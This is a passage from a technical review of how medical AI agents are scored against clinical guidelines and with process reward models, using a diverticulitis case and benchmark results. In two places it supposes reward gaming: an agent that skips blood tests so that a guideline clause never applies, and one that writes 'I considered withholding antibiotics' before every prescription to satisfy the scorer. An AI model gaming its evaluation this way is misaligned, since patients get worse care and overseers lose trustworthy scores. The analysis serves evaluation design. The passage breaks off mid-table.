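In medicine, such a gap could be a missing exemption for immunocompromised patients or a missed change in antibiotic advice. A guideline panel has already looked for these exceptions. If a model writes the criteria from memory, they may be out of date, and a reviewer can't trace them to a recommendation.

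Evidence from other fields suggests that the loss can be large. Chen and colleagues' survey describes a test with 1,147 difficult pairs of responses, in which replacing model-written criteria with human-written ones improved judges' accuracy by an average of 27%. The model-written criteria tended to cover format and length, and often missed whether a response was feasible or safe. In another test, carelessly generated criteria lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% with no rubric to 42.9%.

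## Why guideline clauses do not map neatly onto actions

Scoring an agent against a guideline means matching a sentence about a class of patients with something the agent did for one of them, whether a judge model reads the guideline, a program runs it or experts distil it into criteria. This is difficult partly because a clause may apply only under certain conditions. The American clause on antibiotics, discussed earlier, applies only after a scan has shown that the disease is uncomplicated. A British clause about the scan itself illustrates the difficulty further.

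### One clause, part by part

NICE's *Diverticular disease* (2019) is the British guideline on the condition. Its recommendation 1.3.5 is for hospital doctors and breaks down as follows.

| Part | Content of recommendation 1.3.5 |
|---|---|
| Population | People with suspected complicated acute diverticulitis |
| Condition | Raised inflammatory markers (substances in the blood that increase with inflammation) |
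| Action | Offer a contrast CT scan |
| Timing | Within 24 hours of hospital admission |
| Exception | If contrast CT is unsafe for the patient, a non-contrast CT, an MRI or an ultrasound scan, depending on local expertise |
| Strength | Strong, shown by the verb "offer" |

This is a well-written clause, with a concrete action and a deadline. It is still hard to score the 54-year-old woman's case against it.

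At step 1, the agent takes a history and examines her. The clause doesn't cover this step, but the findings determine whether it applies to her. NICE tells doctors to suspect complicated disease when the pain is uncontrolled and the patient has at least one further sign, such as a rigid abdomen, a mass or symptoms of sepsis. She has none of these, so the clause does not apply to her.

At step 2, the agent prescribes antibiotics, which recommendation 1.3.5 doesn't mention. The agent has not ordered blood tests, so nobody knows whether the patient's inflammatory markers are raised.

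At step 3, the agent orders a CT scan. The guideline clause calls for that action, but it doesn't cover this patient. The trajectory doesn't record whether the scan used contrast, or whether or when the hospital admitted her.

On a strict reading, the right verdict on all three steps is "not applicable". A scorer that mainly compares wording would give step 3 full marks, because both the clause and the step mention a CT scan. The American and Korean guidelines would support that score, since both recommend CT whenever doctors suspect diverticulitis.

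### Vague wording

Recommendation 1.3.5 gives no threshold for "raised". Elsewhere NICE recommends antibiotics for patients with "significant comorbidity", and Peery and colleagues advise them for patients who are "medically complex" or have "markedly elevated" markers. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* (Woolf, Schünemann and colleagues, 2012) reports complaints about such "weasel words", with "if clinically appropriate" as a typical example. A judge model will return a score for a clause like this, but the score will depend on what the model treats as appropriate.

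Doctors also have trouble following vague guidelines. Woolf and colleagues cite a study by Grol and others in which Dutch general practitioners followed vague recommendations 35% of the time and clear ones 67% of the time. Some of that gap may arise because panels write vaguely about the hardest decisions. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* describes an experiment that avoided this problem by giving clinicians the same invented patients with either specific or non-specific recommendations. Clinicians given specific recommendations ordered more of the appropriate tests and fewer of the inappropriate ones. So when an agent scores badly on a vague clause, the wording may be partly responsible.

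Some clauses contain no action to match against an agent's steps. Woolf and colleagues cite a review of 1,275 recommendations from an American clearinghouse, in which 31.6% did not present an action that anyone could carry out.

The best measurements of vagueness come from drug labels. In *Comprehensibility of Contraindications in German, UK and US Summaries of Product Characteristics*, Andrikyan and colleagues (2022) collected 3,999 statements about when doctors must not give a drug, covering 158 drugs in three countries. They called a statement clear if nearly all prescribers would agree on whether it applied to a given patient. They called it codable if a computer could check it using standard medical codes or an expert-written algorithm based on such data. They found that 26.8% of the statements were unclear and 62.5% were not codable. A second analyst rated a tenth of the statements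 and agreed almost completely with the first.

At least 35.7% of the statements were clear to a doctor but not codable, based on the difference between the two figures. These are the cases where a language model can help most compared with a fixed program. Statements about the immune system are an extreme example: only 4.9% were unclear, but 92.7% were not codable. For liver disease, 75.7% of the statements were unclear, so a more capable judge model would not help much, because experts would also disagree about what they mean.

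The usual remedy is for clinicians to agree on a threshold before scoring begins, such as a specific level of C-reactive protein, a common inflammatory marker. This makes the scores consistent, but the threshold may be arbitrary. Woolf and colleagues point out that vague wording sometimes reflects the evidence accurately. The evidence shows that cervical smears work at intervals of one to three years, so under a guideline that required one every two years, reasonable care would be scored as wrong.

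### Whether the clause applies

A scorer must establish that a clause applies before judging whether the agent followed it. *Automated Monitoring of Adherence to Evidenced-Based Clinical Guideline Recommendations* (Lichtner, Spies and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for hospital wards that makes these two checks separately. It stores each recommendation as one set of criteria for the patients it covers and another for the treatment they should receive, then compares both with the patient's records. Doctors can view the raw data behind each verdict, since the records may contain errors.

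Separating the checks makes the woman's CT scan easier to interpret. The agent took the action that recommendation 1.3.5 describes, but for a patient the recommendation doesn't cover. That is not a violation, because advising a scan for one group does not mean advising against it for everyone else. The scorer would need a different clause to mark the scan down as unnecessary.

The scorer also has to decide how to count steps where the clause doesn't apply, and that choice can change the result greatly. Suppose the clause is the American advice to confirm diverticulitis with a CT scan, read as a requirement to scan before treating. The clause doesn't apply to step 1, step 2 breaks it and scores 0, and step 3 meets it and scores 1. The table shows the average score for this run and for a longer one with seven more steps to which the clause doesn't apply.

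| "Not applicable" counts as | Average over 3 steps | Average over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| A pass (1) | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| A fail (0) | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| A missing value | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The agent treated the patient in the same way in both runs. Counting the irrelevant steps as passes makes the early prescription barely affect the score in a long run, and counting them as fails lowers the agent's score for taking a thorough history. Leaving them out is usually best, but if the clause applies to only one step, the average can only be 0 or 1, and if it applies to none, there is no average. An agent can also avoid a clause by not finding out whether it applies. If an agent doesn't order blood tests, it won't learn that the markers are raised, and recommendation 1.3.5 won't take effect. A scorer can catch this only if it also checks the preceding recommendation, which is to offer those tests.

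A judge that must answer YES or NO, like GLEAN's, cannot answer "not applicable". When a guideline clause does not apply to a step, the judge's answer may depend on how the prompt is worded.

Models also make mistakes about which clauses apply. Deng, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *CPGPrompt*, had a language model turn three guidelines into decision trees and checked the trees by hand. GPT-4o worked through the trees for invented patients, one yes/no question at a time. With the headache guideline, it found all 98 patients who needed a referral, but its precision of 0.82 implies it also referred 21 or 22 of the 30 who didn't. It had trouble with negations, such as a note that a patient "denies neurological deficits". A step scorer with this weakness would apply an urgent-referral clause to patients with no danger signs, then penalise agents for not referring them.

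The system made no unnecessary referrals under the prostate cancer guideline, which relies mostly on numerical test results, although this finding is based on only five patients. Recording facts as numbers or codes therefore probably helps, but headaches and abdominal pain appear in the record mainly as descriptions.

### Facts that nobody has yet

Some clauses depend on a fact the agent could not have known at the time, as the advice on antibiotics did at step 2.

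A scorer could wait for the scan result before judging the prescription. The scan showed uncomplicated disease, so the prescription would score badly. If the scan had shown an abscess, the same prescription would have scored well, because NICE recommends intravenous antibiotics for patients with a suspected abscess. The agent would have made the same decision with the same information in both cases, so the scores would differ only because of luck.

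It is fairer to judge each step by what the agent knew and to allow "unknown" as a third value beside true and false. The scorer can then check whether the agent should have found out the missing fact before acting. The woman is stable and can wait for a scan, but always requiring the fact first would be dangerous, because a patient with sepsis may need antibiotics at once. NICE allows for this by listing antibiotics for "suspected or confirmed" diverticulitis and telling doctors to review intravenous antibiotics within 48 hours, or after the scan if that is sooner.

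Some facts may also still be unknown when a run ends. Peery and colleagues advise antibiotics for patients with markedly elevated inflammatory markers. The agent never measured the woman's markers, so even after the scan it had not ruled out that reason for prescribing antibiotics.

### Omissions and joint actions

NICE advises doctors to review the need for antibiotics once a CT scan has confirmed uncomplicated disease. In the running case, the agent gives its diagnosis and stops, leaving the prescription on the chart. There is no step to mark down, as with the missing enzyme test in the pancreatitis example. The agent also never offers simple pain relief or tells the patient to come back if she gets worse, both of which NICE recommends for patients who are systemically well.

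To catch omissions, a scorer has to start from the clause, as compiled pathways do. It can open an entry when the clause begins to apply, close it when the agent takes the required action, and record a zero if the agent has not done so by the time it is due.

An action missing from the record may still have been done. Lichtner and colleagues tested their system at a large Berlin hospital on a recommendation to give dexamethasone, a steroid, to patients with severe or critical COVID-19. During the second wave, the system found that more than 70% of the relevant patients had received the recommended treatment. Most of the rest had already received steroids at another hospital before being transferred, and those records were in a different system. An agent's trajectory has similar gaps. The task may end at the diagnosis, leaving the antibiotic review to whoever takes over, and a nurse may have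 given pain relief before the agent saw the patient.

Other clauses take several actions to satisfy. NICE's recommendation on blood tests covers a full blood count, urea and electrolytes, and C-reactive protein. If an agent orders the full blood count at step 2 and C-reactive protein at step 4, but never orders urea and electrolytes, the scorer can give it two-thirds of the credit or none. Partial credit is reasonable here because each test is useful on its own. It would be misleading for the support desk described earlier, because a refund is unsafe if the agent skips the eligibility check, even if it identifies the customer and finds the order.

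Courses of treatment raise the same problem over a longer period. If a guideline recommends giving a drug daily for ten days, no single dose satisfies it, and until the tenth day the correct verdict is only that the agent has complied so far. A scorer that must give each step a final mark immediately can't represent this. It could instead mark the whole course at the end, but that would be too late to prevent a mistake.

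### Time limits

Suppose a second patient has uncontrolled pain and a rigid abdomen, which make complicated disease a real possibility. She arrives at 10:00 on Monday, and her blood tests show raised markers. The hospital admits her at 14:00. The agent orders a contrast CT at 20:00, and the scan takes place at 15:00 on Tuesday.

NICE tells doctors to "offer a contrast CT scan within 24 hours of hospital admission", which could set a deadline for the offer or for the scan. The agent ordered the scan six hours after admission, and the patient had it 25 hours after admission. The agent passes if the deadline is for the offer, but if it is for the scan, the patient had it an hour late, possibly because the scanner was busy. If the scorer counted from arrival instead of admission, the scan would be five hours late.

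Many trajectories lack the information needed for any of these calculations. Zhang and colleagues' notation, for example, doesn't include times for observations or actions. In a simulated clinic, results may also come back as soon as the agent asks for them, so no delay can occur.

Language models have trouble with time-based conditions even when the text states the times. When Deng and colleagues had a model turn guidelines into decision trees, it extracted these conditions less precisely than clinical ones. GPT-4o then had trouble applying them to patients with back pain. The guideline distinguishes a first episode that began within the last 12 weeks from pain that began within 12 weeks but has not improved after one to six weeks. The same patient can fit both descriptions at different visits. GPT-4o sometimes failed to combine the phrases in a note and choose the right branch.

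The system's overall F1 score for choosing the right action was 0.72 for back pain, 0.77 for prostate cancer and 0.44 for headache. F1 combines the share of right answers that a system finds with the share of its answers that are right. Time-based conditions are therefore not the worst problem in these guidelines, though the experiment did not isolate their effect from other differences between the diseases.

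Ordinary code is better suited to this arithmetic. A developer can record the time of every event and have the code subtract one time from another. Clinicians still have to decide which event to count from, and for many clauses that event is the onset of symptoms, which patients remember only roughly.

### "Must", "offer" and "consider"

In British guidelines, the verb in a recommendation shows how binding the recommendation is. According to NICE's *Interpreting the evidence and writing the guideline*, panels use "must" for legal duties and for cases where ignoring the advice could have serious consequences. They use "offer" for strong recommendations and "consider" when benefits and harms are more closely balanced.

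Each verb needs a different test. "Offer" leaves the choice to the patient, so if the second patient declines the scan, her doctor has still followed recommendation 1.3.5. Checking only for a CT order would record a failure, so the scorer also has to read the conversation.

Clauses that use the word "consider" are even harder to score. For patients who are systemically well, NICE tells doctors to "consider a no antibiotic prescribing strategy". An agent that considers this strategy and then prescribes antibiotics has complied. The only evidence that it considered the strategy would be in its written reasoning, which may not reflect how it made the decision. An agent could also learn to write "I considered withholding antibiotics" before every prescription.

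The guidelines also differ in how firmly they oppose antibiotics for an otherwise healthy patient whose scan shows uncomplicated disease.

| Guideline | Advice | Reasonable verdict on a prescription |
|---|---|---|
| Sartelli and colleagues | Recommend not prescribing (strong) | Error, unless the agent gives a good reason |
| Guideline Central, for the American guideline | Suggest against routine use (conditional) | Questionable |
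| Lee and colleagues | Treatment without antibiotics "may be considered" (conditional) | Acceptable |
| NICE | Consider not prescribing (weak) | Acceptable |

The strength of a recommendation can also change with the patient's age. For immunocompetent elderly patients, *The WSES/SICG/ACOI/SICUT/AcEMC/SIFIPAC guidelines for diagnosis and treatment of acute left colonic diverticulitis* makes only a conditional recommendation against antibiotics, based on very low-quality evidence.

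A scorer can weight each clause by its strength. Under the GRADE system, as Woolf and colleagues explain it, policymakers can adopt a strong recommendation as a standard in most situations, whereas doctors should expect a conditional one to lead to different choices for different patients. An agent that followed a conditional recommendation every time would probably be ignoring what some patients want. A scorer can therefore reasonably treat departures from strong recommendations as likely errors and flag departures from conditional ones for a reviewer. However, 52.6% of the recommendations in the American clearinghouse review had no stated strength, and even strong recommendations are not binding. NICE states that applying its recommendations is "not mandatory" and expects doctors to take each patient's needs and preferences into account.

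### Conflicting, local and outdated guidelines

Guidelines can conflict over which action to take, as well as how strongly to recommend it. *Routine antibiotics may not be needed to treat uncomplicated right diverticulitis* describes such a conflict over disease on the right side of the bowel. The 2019 Japanese guideline recommends antibiotics for uncomplicated cases because there were too few studies to justify withholding them. The international guideline advises treating right-sided disease like left-sided disease, which usually means no antibiotics. An agent that withheld antibiotics in Tokyo would have broken the Japanese guideline but followed the international one, which a later randomised trial supported.

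Whether a drug is the right choice can also depend on the country. Peery and colleagues list moxifloxacin, a fluoroquinolone antibiotic, among the ordinary options for uncomplicated disease. Since a safety warning in January 2024, doctors in Britain may prescribe fluoroquinolones only when other commonly recommended antibiotics are inappropriate.

A scorer could accept any step that at least one respected guideline supports, but with enough guidelines almost everything would pass. GLEAN uses the lowest of several ratings, which would let too few steps pass. The most sensible approach is for the hospital to choose the guideline before anyone scores the agent. Lichtner and colleagues similarly recommend that each hospital's staff review guideline updates before their system starts to use them. Choosing a guideline in advance still doesn't settle how to score clauses that depend on local conditions.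 When contrast CT is unsafe, the right alternative under recommendation 1.3.5 depends on "local expertise", and a trajectory is unlikely to record whether an experienced ultrasound operator was on duty.

Because guidelines are updated, a scorer must also record dates and should judge each decision against the version in force that day. Lichtner and colleagues warn that their system could report patients as wrongly treated only because the recommendation had changed. Their data begin in March 2020, before the trial that showed dexamethasone worked, so the early patients count as untreated even though their doctors had no recommendation to use it.

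A document's publication date is only a rough guide to how current it is. Lee and colleagues published the Korean guideline in June 2026, but their main literature search ended in February 2022. An old document may also still be correct. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o sometimes followed guidelines published after its release, in some cases because the new version had kept a recommendation from the old one.

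### Finding the right text

Even when the hospital has chosen a guideline, a search may return the wrong copy. A Swiss medical centre's website hosts the original version of NICE's *Diverticular disease* (2019), which predates the fluoroquinolone warning. The NICE copy from 2024 has the same title and publication date, 27 November 2019, and their front pages differ only in the copyright year. Searching by title and date doesn't distinguish the two copies, so a developer needs to store a version number or a fixed copy of the approved text.

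A search can also find the right document but the wrong clause. Besides recommendation 1.3.5, NICE has a recommendation to offer contrast CT to patients with a suspected abscess. It lists the same alternatives in the same words but has no 24-hour limit and doesn't require raised markers. A search for text similar to "orders a contrast CT scan" would probably rate the two clauses almost equally. Searching by the patient's condition works better, but it will miss the abscess clause if the agent missed the signs of an abscess.

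Letting a judge model rely on its memory of the guidelines would be risky. Tan and colleagues asked eight models to spot the recommendation in a conversation between a doctor and a patient and name the guideline it came from. The models identified between 71.1% and 89.6% of the recommendations but gave the right title for only 3.6% to 29.7% of them.

### What happens with 32,155 clauses

Tan and colleagues also ran what is probably the largest clause-by-clause test so far of whether models follow guidelines. They extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines and had a language model write a conversation around each one. They then cut each conversation just before the doctor applied the recommendation and had the tested model write the next reply. GPT-4o scored the reply 1 if it contained the recommendation and 0 if it didn't. The table shows four of the eight models, all now superseded.

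| Model | Spots the recommendation | Names the guideline | Follows the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 7.9% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.4% | 5.3% | 21.8% |

The difference between the first and last columns only partly reflects what Tan and colleagues interpret as a gap between knowing guidelines and applying them. The tasks also differ in whether the model is given the answer. The answer is already in the conversation when the model has to spot a recommendation, but the model has to produce it when writing the next reply. Results were slightly worse for recommendations where a mistake could cause death or severe harm within days, and GPT-5 followed 61.3% of these.

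Cohen's kappa for the judge's agreement with human annotators was 0.84 for spotting recommendations, 0.62 for naming guidelines and 0.70 for judging whether replies followed a recommendation. These figures leave out cases where the annotators gave half marks, which the judge couldn't give. The kappa of 0.70 therefore covers only the clearer cases, because the annotators gave half marks in about 44% of their assessments of whether replies followed a recommendation, more often than either full marks or zero. The judge gave 0 to 57% of the replies that received half marks and 1 to the rest.

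In one example of a partial match, the guideline recommended tebentafusp, a drug for a rare eye cancer. GPT-4o, the model being tested, said only that newer treatments "like immunotherapy" might be an option. The judge counted this as following the recommendation because tebentafusp is an immunotherapy. By the same logic, an agent that suggested "some kind of imaging" would satisfy recommendation 1.3.5.

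Allowing half marks would fit the annotators' behaviour better, but it would give the same score to very different faults, such as naming the right drug at the wrong dose and mentioning only the right type of drug. Scoring the action, the timing and the exception separately keeps these faults apart but requires more judgements per clause.

### Where one step ends

The next-reply rule also lowers the adherence rates. A model that asks about allergies first and would recommend the drug in a later reply gets 0, the same as one that would never recommend it. With a window of two or three replies, some of those failures would become passes. GPT-5's 63.2% is therefore the share of recommendations it gave in the very next reply, and it might have given others later.

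Agents that use tools have the same problem in another form. Suppose an agent orders three blood tests in separate steps, prescribes antibiotics and then orders a CT scan. If every step passes except the prescription, its average score is 4/5 = 0.80. An agent that orders all three blood tests in one step but otherwise does the same things averages 2/3 = 0.67, even though the patients receive identical care. If a third agent puts the blood tests, the antibiotics and the scan into a single step, the scorer has to give one mark to a step that is partly right and partly wrong.

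A better rule is to start a new step only when the agent receives new information. Everything it does between two observations then counts as one decision because it is based on the same facts. But the first agent still gets a higher score if the system returns each blood result separately, so the scorer would also need to group related orders. The rule doesn't help with the third agent, because its message doesn't show whether the patient should take the antibiotics immediately or only if the scan confirms the diagnosis. Without knowing that, the scorer can't tell whether the agent followed the advice to scan first.

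## Learned process reward models and how they compare

A process reward model (PRM) avoids most of these difficulties because it learns from steps that people or models have marked right or wrong. Nobody has to match clauses with actions, set a threshold for "raised" inflammatory markers, or write a rule for steps that no clause covers.

A PRM can also learn things that no guideline contains. Doctors know that repeating a normal blood test three times in an hour is pointless, but a guideline panel is unlikely to write that down. A model could learn it from enough marked examples. Ding's finding that AdaRubric sometimes missed a field's unwritten conventions suggests that such knowledge matters. Training can help even when the rules are written down, as it did for the small fine-tuned model in CompliBench.

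### How a PRM learns

The developer puts a marker after each step, and the model predicts a plus or a minus there. The step's score $r_i$ is the probability of the plus, ignoring all other tokens. Training minimises

$$L=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\bigl(y_i\log r_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\bigr)$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a step marked right and 0 for one marked wrong. If the early antibiotics in the diverticulitis case have a label of 0, a score of 0.9 for that step adds 2.30 to the loss and a score of 0.2 adds only 0.22. An outcome reward model (ORM) uses the same formula with one label for the whole trajectory, so it treats the antibiotics as part of a success.

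To choose between trajectories, the developer has to combine the step scores into one number. If the three steps score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, the average is 0.67, the minimum is 0.2 and the product is 0.16. With the minimum or the product, a trajectory that ends in the right diagnosis can still score low because of one bad step.

### Where the step labels come from

Researchers first relied on people to mark steps. OpenAI's PRM800K, a 2023 collection of human-marked steps in mathematical solutions, gave the first clear evidence that PRMs outperform ORMs in mathematics, according to *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). But human marking was too expensive to scale.

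Math-Shepherd, also from 2023, replaced human labelers with sampling. A model continues the solution several times from a given step. The step's soft label is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer, and its hard label is 1 if any of them does. With eight continuations from each step, the diverticulitis case might look like this.

| Continued from | Right diagnosis reached | Soft label | Hard label |
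|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1, history and examination | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Step 2, antibiotics before any test | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Step 3, CT scan | 8 of 8 | 1.00 | 1 |

The antibiotics step gets the same labels as the history step, because prescribing antibiotics doesn't stop the agent from ordering a scan later. The labels are also noisy. With eight continuations, a soft label of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.15. Labeling even this short trajectory took 24 continuations.

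A stricter definition of success would correct the label for step 2. If a run succeeded only when it reached the right diagnosis without unjustified treatment, every continuation from step 2 would fail. But someone would then have to judge the treatment in every sampled run, which is what the PRM is supposed to do.

Sampling can also give a sound step a bad label. If a case is so hard that the model nearly always gets it wrong, even a perfect first step leads to eight failures. *Med-PRM* (Yun, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) measured how well different labels agreed with the marks of a physician and two senior medical students. On easier exam questions, the correlation was 0.64 for soft labels and 0.70 for hard labels. On questions that the model answered correctly less than 10% of the time, it fell to 0.34 and 0.31. For labels from a judge model that read relevant medical texts, the correlation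 was 0.74 on the easier questions and 0.71 on the harder ones. The comparison covered 180 steps from only six questions.

PRMs for agents often measure progress instead of correctness. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) scores a step by its promise, which is how likely the agent is to reach its goal from there, and by its progress, which is how much the step improved that chance. This makes sense for tasks such as web shopping, where many clicks are neither right nor wrong. In the table above, the antibiotics would have a promise of 0.75 and a progress of zero, so they would look unnecessary but harmless. The score would penalise them only if the goal included safe treatment.

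Planting errors is another way to get labels. The developer has a model insert a mistake into a good solution, so the mistake's location is known without further labeling. These labels are precise and easy to produce, but a scorer that finds planted errors may not find the ones that agents make on their own.

### Guidelines as a source of labels

Of the learned scorers, Med-PRM is the closest to guideline-based scoring. Yun and colleagues collected 11,678 exam questions, mostly from the American medical licensing exam, and sampled 16 solutions to each. For every question, they retrieved passages from textbooks, two medical reference collections and the guideline collection that GLEAN uses. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, then marked each step 1 if it was logical and medically supported, and 0 otherwise. They also gave Gemini the correct answer and required it to give 0 to any explanation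 that didn't match. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, to predict these labels, which cost about 20 dollars to produce.

Med-PRM uses the guidelines to score new solutions as well as to label training data. When scoring, it reads up to 3,072 tokens of retrieved passages along with the steps. One test question was about a pregnancy with too much amniotic fluid, and the solution gave a blockage in the fetus's urethra as the cause. According to a retrieved passage, this blockage leads to too little fluid, and Med-PRM's scores dropped sharply from the step containing the error onward. A PRM trained on sampled labels, which read no passages, gave the same step a fairly high score.

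Yun and colleagues used several scorers to choose the best of 64 solutions by Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows average accuracy on seven sets of medical questions.

| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One solution, no choice | 64.8% |
| PRM trained on hard sampled labels | 67.5% |
| PRM trained on soft sampled labels | 69.0% |
| Majority vote | 70.0% |
| Med-PRM | 72.4% |

Both PRMs trained on sampled labels did worse than a simple vote, so poor labels can make a PRM not worth using. Judge labels worked better than sampled labels even without retrieved passages, and adding the passages improved results further.

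These results are weak evidence about agents. Two of the seven test sets come from AgentClinic, but Yun and colleagues simplified them by giving the model all the findings at once, so it never had to choose which questions to ask or tests to order. The agreement with experts was measured on the training labels, not on Med-PRM's scores for new cases. The judge that produced those labels had the correct answer, which Med-PRM doesn't have when it scores a case.

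### Steps for things left out

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation*, trained a PRM for a task with no single correct answer. Language models turn conversations between doctors and patients into clinical notes, and the PRM checks the section containing the assessment and treatment plan. With physicians' advice, the researchers treated each sentence and each heading that names a medical problem as a step. They added another step after each problem, and one at the end of the list of problems, to check whether anything was missing.

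These extra steps offer a way to score omissions, which often have no step to attach to in the other methods. In the diverticulitis case, a completeness step at the end of the run could get a minus because the agent never reviewed the antibiotics after the scan. The reviewer would know that something was missing, but not what it was or when it was due.

To create the labels, Wang and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro write factual errors, invented details and vague statements, which they then swapped into good notes. They also deleted sentences and whole problems. This gave them 9,680 faulty notes from 1,272 conversations.

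The PRM picked the good note from among faulty ones in 98.8% of 80 cases, compared with 93.8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had written the errors. It was less accurate at predicting which of three notes physicians preferred, scoring 56.2% compared with 50.0% for Gemini and 33.3% for guessing. Its lead over Gemini on this second test was five cases out of 80, and Wang and colleagues chose the version of the PRM that did best on it. Other versions, trained slightly differently, scored as low as 35.0%. Physicians' preferences are a good example of knowledge that nobody has written down, so this result is disappointing for the idea that training can absorb such knowledge.

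The same model also did better as a PRM, with its step scores multiplied together, than when it gave the whole note a single score, which got 51.2%. The difference was four cases.

### Scoring before the answer is finished

*Process Reward Agents for Steering Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning* (Sohn, Sternal and colleagues, 2026) uses the scorer while the solution is still being written. The answering model proposes 16 next steps for each of four partial solutions. A scorer with 4 billion parameters retrieves medical texts for each of the 64 candidates and rates the new step. The system keeps the four partial solutions with the highest total scores and repeats this until they are complete. A judge model with 235 billion parameters, which read the same kinds of texts, produced the scorer's training labels.

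The table shows accuracy on MedQA, a set of American licensing exam questions, with Qwen3-4B as the answering model.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote over 64 solutions | 74.8% |
| Majority vote, answering model reads retrieved texts | 76.7% |
| Untrained scorer, used at every step | 76.7% |
| Trained scorer, used on finished solutions | 77.6% |
| Trained scorer, used at every step | 81.9% |

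The third and fifth rows give the clearest evidence that training helps. Both scorers started as the same model, had access to the same texts and worked the same way, but the trained one scored 5.2 points higher. Some of that gain probably comes from copying a much stronger judge. Sohn and colleagues don't report how well the 235-billion-parameter model would do as the scorer, so the experiment supports training a small scorer over prompting a small one, but doesn't show that training beats prompting a large one.

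Timing mattered nearly as much as training. The trained scorer did 4.3 points worse when used on finished solutions, even with the best way of combining its step scores.

A hospital can't try 16 treatments on a patient and keep the best four, but it could score each action before the agent carries it out. That would flag the antibiotics before they reached the chart. GLEAN can't currently do this because it needs the final diagnosis to choose its guidelines.

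### The head-to-head with GLEAN

Zhang and colleagues compared GLEAN with Med-PRM and with an ORM that they trained on the same 100 labelled trajectories as GLEAN's calibrator. They also tested two simpler methods, self-consistency and a retrieval baseline. In the retrieval baseline, a judge model receives the whole trajectory and one guideline, and judges once whether the diagnosis is correct. The table shows the results for the 7B agent, with AUROC by disease and Best-of-16 accuracy for all three diseases together.

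| Scorer | Diverticulitis | Cholecystitis | Pancreatitis | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Med-PRM | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 58% |
| ORM | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 64% |
| Self-consistency | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 69% |
| Retrieval baseline | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 72% |
| GLEAN, one guideline | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 74% |
| GLEAN, three guidelines | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 77% |

Med-PRM improved on the 52% accuracy of a single attempt by only six percentage points. Its top ratings were also unreliable, since 37% of the diverticulitis trajectories in the top half of its ranking ended in a wrong diagnosis, compared with 17% for GLEAN with three guidelines.

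GLEAN's lead over the simpler methods depends on having several guidelines. With one guideline, it did slightly worse than self-consistency on diverticulitis with the smaller agent and matched it with the larger one. On pancreatitis, it scored about 0.02 below the retrieval baseline with both agents, so asking one question about the whole trajectory worked better there than rating each step. GLEAN overtook the baseline once it had three guidelines, but the baseline still had only one, and nobody has tested it with three.

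The comparison with learned scorers is weaker than it looks in the table. Med-PRM was trained on exam questions, where all the facts are in the question and the solution takes three to nine short steps. Yun and colleagues set aside only 1,024 tokens for the question and solution, and a hospital trajectory with laboratory results and radiology findings can easily be longer. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they gave Med-PRM the retrieved passages it was trained to use. They chose it because no PRM for diagnostic agents was available, and the result mainly shows that a PRM for exam questions doesn't transfer well to hospital cases.

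The ORM had the right kind of data but very little of it. Fitting GLEAN's calibrator to 100 examples requires estimating only three numbers, while training the ORM adjusts a model with 7 billion parameters. GLEAN makes better use of 100 labels, but the experiment can't show what would happen with 10,000. With the larger agent, the ORM came close to GLEAN. Its Best-of-16 accuracy was 69.7%, compared with 71.7% for GLEAN with one guideline, although GLEAN's judge was now a 30B model and the ORM was still a 7B one.

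None of the PRMs in the comparison was trained on agent trajectories. AgentPRM, or a version of Med-PRM trained on runs from the simulated clinic, would have been a much stronger baseline.

Calibration error is the least fair basis for comparison. On diverticulitis, it was 0.49 for Med-PRM and 0.07 for GLEAN with three guidelines, but only GLEAN's scores had been calibrated. Calibrating Med-PRM's scores with the same 100 labels would probably have removed most of that gap. It would not have changed the AUROC figures, so they are a better guide to how the scorers differ.

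### Trained scorers against prompted models

MedPRMBench tests directly whether scorers can find wrong steps. Zheng and colleagues took 6,500 medical questions with correct solutions and had language models plant errors of 14 kinds, such as a skipped safety check or an invented test result. Eighty-six physicians reviewed the data. The researchers also trained their own PRM, based on Qwen3-8B, on 6,870 separate questions prepared the same way. The balanced score in the table is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding wrong steps and one for recognising correct ones.

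| Scorer | Wrong steps caught | Correct steps accepted | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues' PRM | 75.7% | 95.2% | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 79.0% | 74.3% | 75.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompted | 82.5% | 69.1% | 73.7 |
| Med-PRM | 83.8% | 39.9% | 56.1 |

Before training, Qwen3-8B, a small model, scored 57.5, far below the best general models of early 2026. After training, it scored well above them. Its advantage comes from marking fewer correct steps as wrong, as the general models caught slightly more of the wrong steps.

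Med-PRM did worse than the untrained Qwen model because it also flagged most of the correct steps. The prompt for its training labels presented the solutions to the judge as wrong, which may have tilted the labels towards 0 and led Med-PRM to flag correct steps.

Zheng and colleagues' PRM had a large advantage because the same procedure planted the errors in its training and test data. It may partly recognise how language models write planted errors, although it caught 81% of the wrong steps in expert-written solutions and only 69% in model-written ones, which counts against this explanation. It caught 97.5% of wrong numbers but only 68.8% of missed safety checks and 53.4% of missing prerequisites. Omissions are therefore difficult for learned scorers too, even after training on examples of them.

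A PRM that scores steps well doesn't necessarily choose well between answers. Yun and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues both used their PRMs to pick the best of 64 solutions generated by Llama-3.1-8B, Meerkat-8B and UltraMedical-8B for MedQA questions.

| Answering model | Scorer | Majority vote | Scorer's choice |
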